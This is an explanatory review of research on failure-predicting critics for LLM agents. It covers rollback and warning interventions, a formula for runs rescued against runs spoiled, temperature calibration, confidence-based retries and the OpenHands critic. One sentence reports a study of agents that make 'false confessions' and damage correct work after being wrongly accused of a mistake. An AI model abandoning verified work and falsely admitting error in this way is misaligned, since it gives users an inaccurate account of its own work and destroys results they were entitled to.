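The test covered 100 HotPotQA tasks, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 tasks from ALFWorld, the household simulation, which the critic had never seen in training. The figures are success rates averaged over two or three runs, and "calibrated" means that the researchers had applied temperature scaling to the critic's scores:

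| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Rollback | Rollback, calibrated | Warning | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
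| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.0% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 16.5% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no intervention beat the agent working alone, and MiniMax lost 25 to 35 percentage points. On ALFWorld, the changes ranged from −1.3 to +2.8 points.

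MiniMax's losses are far too large to be chance, but many of the other differences could be. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that the GAIA test had too few tasks to reliably detect changes smaller than 12 points. The limit was 5 points on HotPotQA and 4 on ALFWorld, and even the largest ALFWorld gain was smaller than that. They report a one-sided p-value of 0.014 for that gain and treat it as evidence only of the effect's direction.

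### How good was the critic?

The AUROC of 0.936 was computed on 1,372 scored steps from only 21 tasks. If outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.5, the steps would carry about as much information as 41 independent observations. The figure also pools steps from different tasks, so a critic could reach it largely by separating hard tasks from easy ones.

A small exploratory test gave no sign that the critic could tell a successful attempt at a task from a failed one. The researchers took tasks on which an agent had succeeded in one run and failed in another, and checked which attempt the critic preferred. It picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, or 9 of 19 in total. Nineteen cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

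The small gains on ALFWorld aren't evidence that the critic's ability to predict failure transferred to a new domain. Qwen failed on 94% of those tasks without the critic, so almost any prediction of failure would have been right, and the paper reports no AUROC for ALFWorld to show whether the critic could tell failing runs from successful ones.

Making the critic larger didn't help. A version with 14 billion parameters and the same training settings had an AUROC of 0.905, and the best of four large versions reached 0.927. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training data limited its performance.

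### Rescued runs against spoiled ones

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the agent's failure rate without the critic, $r$ the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of succeeding runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r-(1-p)\,d.$$

This is positive when $pr > d - pd$, or $p(r+d)>d$, which gives the condition

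$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In one run of Qwen on 100 HotPotQA tasks, the agent alone failed on 42. With the critic, it solved 7 of these ($r=0.17$) but failed on 11 of the 58 it had solved before ($d=0.19$), a net loss of four tasks. At these rates, intervening would help only if the agent alone failed on more than 53% of tasks.

If $r$ and $d$ are equal, the agent must fail more than half the time. This is why Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before anyone turns such a critic on. Their own pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen and found $p=0.89$, $r=0.12$ and $d=0.56$. The threshold is $0.56/0.68=0.82$, which the failure rate exceeds, and the expected gain is

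$$0.89\times0.12-0.11\times0.56=0.045,$$

or about 4.5 percentage points.

That figure isn't an independent prediction, because the formula only restates the result of the pilot's own runs, in which rollback raised success by 4.7 points. In the full test, rollback raised success by 2.1 points without calibration and 1.1 with it. The pilot correctly indicated that rollback would help Qwen but overstated the gain.

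The estimate of $d$ is also very uncertain when an agent rarely succeeds. If the pilot ran each task three times, as the full test did, its 10.7% success rate means 16 successes, about 9 of which the critic turned into failures. Even if those runs were independent, the 95% interval for $d$ would be 0.33 to 0.77. With $r$ fixed at 0.12, the threshold could be from 0.73 to 0.87.

Ordinary randomness inflates both rates. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, running it a second time with no critic would "rescue" half of its failures and "spoil" half of its successes. The two effects cancel in $\Delta$, but looking only at $r$ and $d$ would make the intervention seem powerful. A pilot that also compared two runs without the critic would show how much of $d$ the interruptions caused.

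The paper's pooled counts of rescued and spoiled runs don't match its main results. For MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA together, it lists 61 rescued runs and 62 spoiled ones, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged. The success rates in the table are safer to rely on.

### What calibration changed

Temperature scaling improved the critic's calibration considerably for two of the agents:

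| Agent | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction | Interventions per task, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.27 | 0.245 | 0.136 | 44% | 2.36 → 1.74 |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.81 | 0.355 | 0.150 | 58% | 2.50 → 0.73 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1.05 | 0.133 | 0.129 | 3% | 2.78 → 2.71 |

With a fixed threshold, dividing the critic's log-odds by a temperature has the same effect as raising the threshold on the original scores. A calibrated score of 0.6 corresponds to an original score of 0.72 for Qwen, 0.97 for GLM and 0.605 for MiniMax. Calibration therefore made the program intervene less often, especially for GLM.

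Calibrating the critic didn't prevent the losses. On HotPotQA, it changed the results by no more than 2 points in either direction, and every calibrated version still did worse than the agent alone. MiniMax had the best-calibrated critic before any correction, but its performance dropped the most.

On ALFWorld, the uncalibrated scores did better in five of six comparisons, though never by more than 2 points. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to calibration suppressing early interventions that could have rescued a run. The paper says in one place that the ALFWorld temperatures came from ALFWorld validation data and in another that they came from question-answering data, so it isn't clear whether calibration did worse because it was fitted to a different task.

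Choosing a different threshold didn't help either. With calibrated rollback, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was between 43% and 54% at all six thresholds tested from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 57% without a critic.

### Why the interruptions did harm

In every spoiled run that the researchers examined, the agent had succeeded within its first two steps when it worked without interventions. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, spelled in English. Without interventions, the agent correctly answered "Gweilo" at once. After three interventions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters.

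Interruptions could also keep an agent from answering. After a rollback, the agent searched again, which triggered another rollback, until it ran out of steps. The share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

The critic raised many false alarms. In the run of Qwen described above, it intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 tasks, although the agent failed only 42 when working alone. The critic therefore repeatedly interrupted at least 36 tasks that the agent could solve without help. Vasudev and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to how the agents responded to correction, but a critic with fewer false alarms on easy tasks would have given the agents fewer corrections to respond to.

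One experiment, using Qwen on HotPotQA, compared the critic with simple rules for when to intervene. The success rate was 51% with the critic, 49% with equally frequent interventions at random moments, and 53% when interventions were allowed only after step 5. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but the results suggest that the critic's choice of moment added little.

Waiting until late in a run to roll back doesn't always help. On ALFWorld, Qwen's success rate was 5.8% without rollbacks, 7.9% with rollbacks at any step, and 4.3% with only late rollbacks. A more detailed warning about the current step, written by the agent's own model, raised Qwen's HotPotQA result from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

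The researchers then calculated how much a perfect predictor of failure could gain by intervening only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail. On HotPotQA, the gains were 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Perfect selection between two finished attempts would have gained more for every agent (11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively), but it requires a second full attempt. No real critic is perfect, so both sets of figures are upper limits.

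### A good alarm needs a good response

An agent can also respond to an alarm by starting again. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that the value of restarting depends on how often the new attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. Suppose half of all attempts would fail, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It then flags 50% of all attempts, made up of 45% that would fail and 5% that would succeed. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability $q$, restarting the flagged ones changes the success rate by $0.5q-0.05$. Restarting therefore lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points when $q=0$ and raises it by 35 when $q=0.8$, although the monitor is 90% accurate in both cases.

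The same researchers also studied restarts in a coding agent on 19 selected tasks, using a fixed cutoff instead of a critic. Restarting after 16 of 30 model calls seemed to gain 2.3 points with one model, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. With a second model, restarting lost 42.3 points because attempts still running at that point were often about to succeed.

Robot monitors can also score well on detection without improving results. In *RESCUE* (2026), monitors passed 61 of 75 evaluations across five measures of detection and timing. But in all 15 combinations of monitor and test setting, acting on the alarms did no better than never intervening. With the same alarms, replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery routine cut the excess cost by factors of 3.1 to 13.4.

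An agent can also do more with a specific error than with a general prediction of failure. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave agents the error messages from their own failed actions and up to three retries. Across 96 comparisons on six benchmarks, adding this feedback never lowered a score by 5 points or more. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, it fixed 24.2% of a small Qwen agent's failures that had produced a visible error, and 1.5% of those that hadn't. On spreadsheet tasks the two rates were much closer, at 21.5% and 17.4%.

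Requiring evidence can also protect correct work from a false alarm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after someone wrongly accuses them of a mistake. It reports that a rule against undoing verified work without new, checkable evidence cut the severity of false confessions by about 57%.

### Trying again after a finished attempt

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an agent's confidence only after the agent had finished an attempt. The agents searched the web for obscure facts and gave each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the score reached a threshold, the program returned the answer. Otherwise it started a new attempt, up to a limit of ten. If no attempt reached the threshold, it returned the answer with the highest score.

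In one example, an agent had to identify a short film about a bullied pupil. It spent about 70 steps on its first attempt and gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 82, below the threshold. On its second attempt, it found the right film in 18 steps and gave a confidence of 96.

The agents were badly overconfident. No group of answers with a stated confidence of 90 to 94 was right more than 53.3% of the time. But answers with a confidence below 70 were almost never right, so the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers used 500 questions from another dataset to choose the threshold, which was the lowest score above which accuracy exceeded the overall average by a set percentage. This method did not require the scores to equal success rates.

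The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, with the average number of attempts in brackets:

| Method | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% (1) | 38.0% (1) | 29.5% (1) | 51.1% (1) |
| Majority vote | 47.5% (10) | 50.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) | 59.9% (10) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% (10) | 53.3% (10) | 38.7% (10) | 59.9% (10) |
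| Fresh attempt when confidence is low | 52.1% (3.76) | 51.6% (2.32) | 41.3% (5.67) | 59.2% (3.43) |
| At least one of ten correct | 70.3% (10) | 74.7% (10) | 68.6% (10) | 82.0% (10) |

Fresh attempts scored 8 to 18 points higher than a single attempt and roughly matched the weighted vote with a fraction of the compute. A false alarm does harm here only if a later wrong answer receives higher confidence than the first answer, because the program keeps the first answer and can still return it.

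Passing information from one attempt to the next had mixed effects. Telling the agent to avoid its earlier low-confidence answers raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on BrowseComp to 54.5% but lowered DeepSeek's on the Chinese questions from 59.2% to 54.3%. The instruction also rules out any correct answer the agent gave with low confidence.

### A critic with a threshold in agent software

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, offers its users a critic. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained it on about 150,000 segments of real use, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent signalled that it had finished. They measured success by code survival, the share of the agent's code that remained in the final accepted change, but only about 4% of the segments had this label. They therefore also trained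 the critic to predict 24 features of behaviour, such as insufficient testing, which another language model had labelled for every segment.

On new segments from real use, the critic predicted code survival with an AUROC of 0.69. A critic trained only on benchmark attempts scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

The researchers tested the real-use critic by accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5, with up to eight attempts at each SWE-bench task. This raised the success rate by 17.7 points over a random choice and took 1.35 attempts on average. The test covered only the 148 tasks with both successes and failures among the eight attempts. Selection can't change the success rate on the other 352, so the gain over all 500 tasks would be about 5 points.

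The size of this gain is hard to interpret because the same procedure gained 12.9 points with the benchmark-trained critic, even though that critic's best-of-8 choices succeeded less often than random ones (45.6% versus 57.9%). Wang and colleagues take the low number of attempts as a sign of better calibration, but a critic that simply gave higher scores would also accept attempts sooner.

According to *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026), a low score can stop a run early or make the agent retry. OpenHands' documentation for the command-line version, *Critic (Experimental)*, explains how retries work. If the predicted chance of success is below 60%, or the predicted chance of a specific problem is above 75%, the program sends the agent the scores and prompts it to review its work, up to three times. Users have to turn this option on, and they can change the thresholds.

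According to OpenHands' *Critic* guide, the critic in the graphical version scores a message or finished work by default, not every action. This avoids the early interruptions that did the damage in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments. But after a warning, the agent revises the same files instead of starting a separate attempt, so a false alarm can lead it to break working code. Wang and colleagues tested selection among separate attempts, so their results don't establish how often such revisions help or harm.

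### Searches that can restore an earlier state

A tree search can try another action without telling the agent that the first one looked bad, so it can avoid the confusion that warnings caused in MiniMax.

Restoring an earlier state isn't enough if the program discards the original branch. Vasudev and colleagues tested calibrated rollback without any message to the agent, which is close to a search that permanently drops a low-scoring action. Success on HotPotQA was 53.7% for Qwen and 68.0% for GLM, compared with 57.0% and 70.3% without a critic. These losses are small enough to be due to chance, but the rollback produced no gain. Beam search discards branches in the same way, so it can also lose a correct answer to an early false alarm.

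A search that keeps both branches can recover from a false alarm. Suppose it finishes both and, when only one succeeds, chooses that one with probability $c$. It then keeps a share $c$ of the rescues and loses a share $1-c$ of the successes that the new branch would have spoiled, so the condition becomes

$$p>\frac{d(1-c)}{rc+d(1-c)}.$$

In the run with 7 rescues and 11 spoiled successes, choosing between the two branches with 80% accuracy would keep 5.6 rescues and lose 2.2 successes on average. The net loss of four tasks would become a net gain of 3.4, but the agent would have to finish a second branch. With the ALFWorld pilot's rates, the minimum failure rate at which acting on warnings helps would fall from 0.82 to 0.54.

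If the choice between branches is no better than a coin toss, $c$ is 0.5 and the threshold is the same as for an interruption. The critic in these experiments picked the successful attempt in 9 of 19 cases, so keeping both branches might not have made the critic useful.
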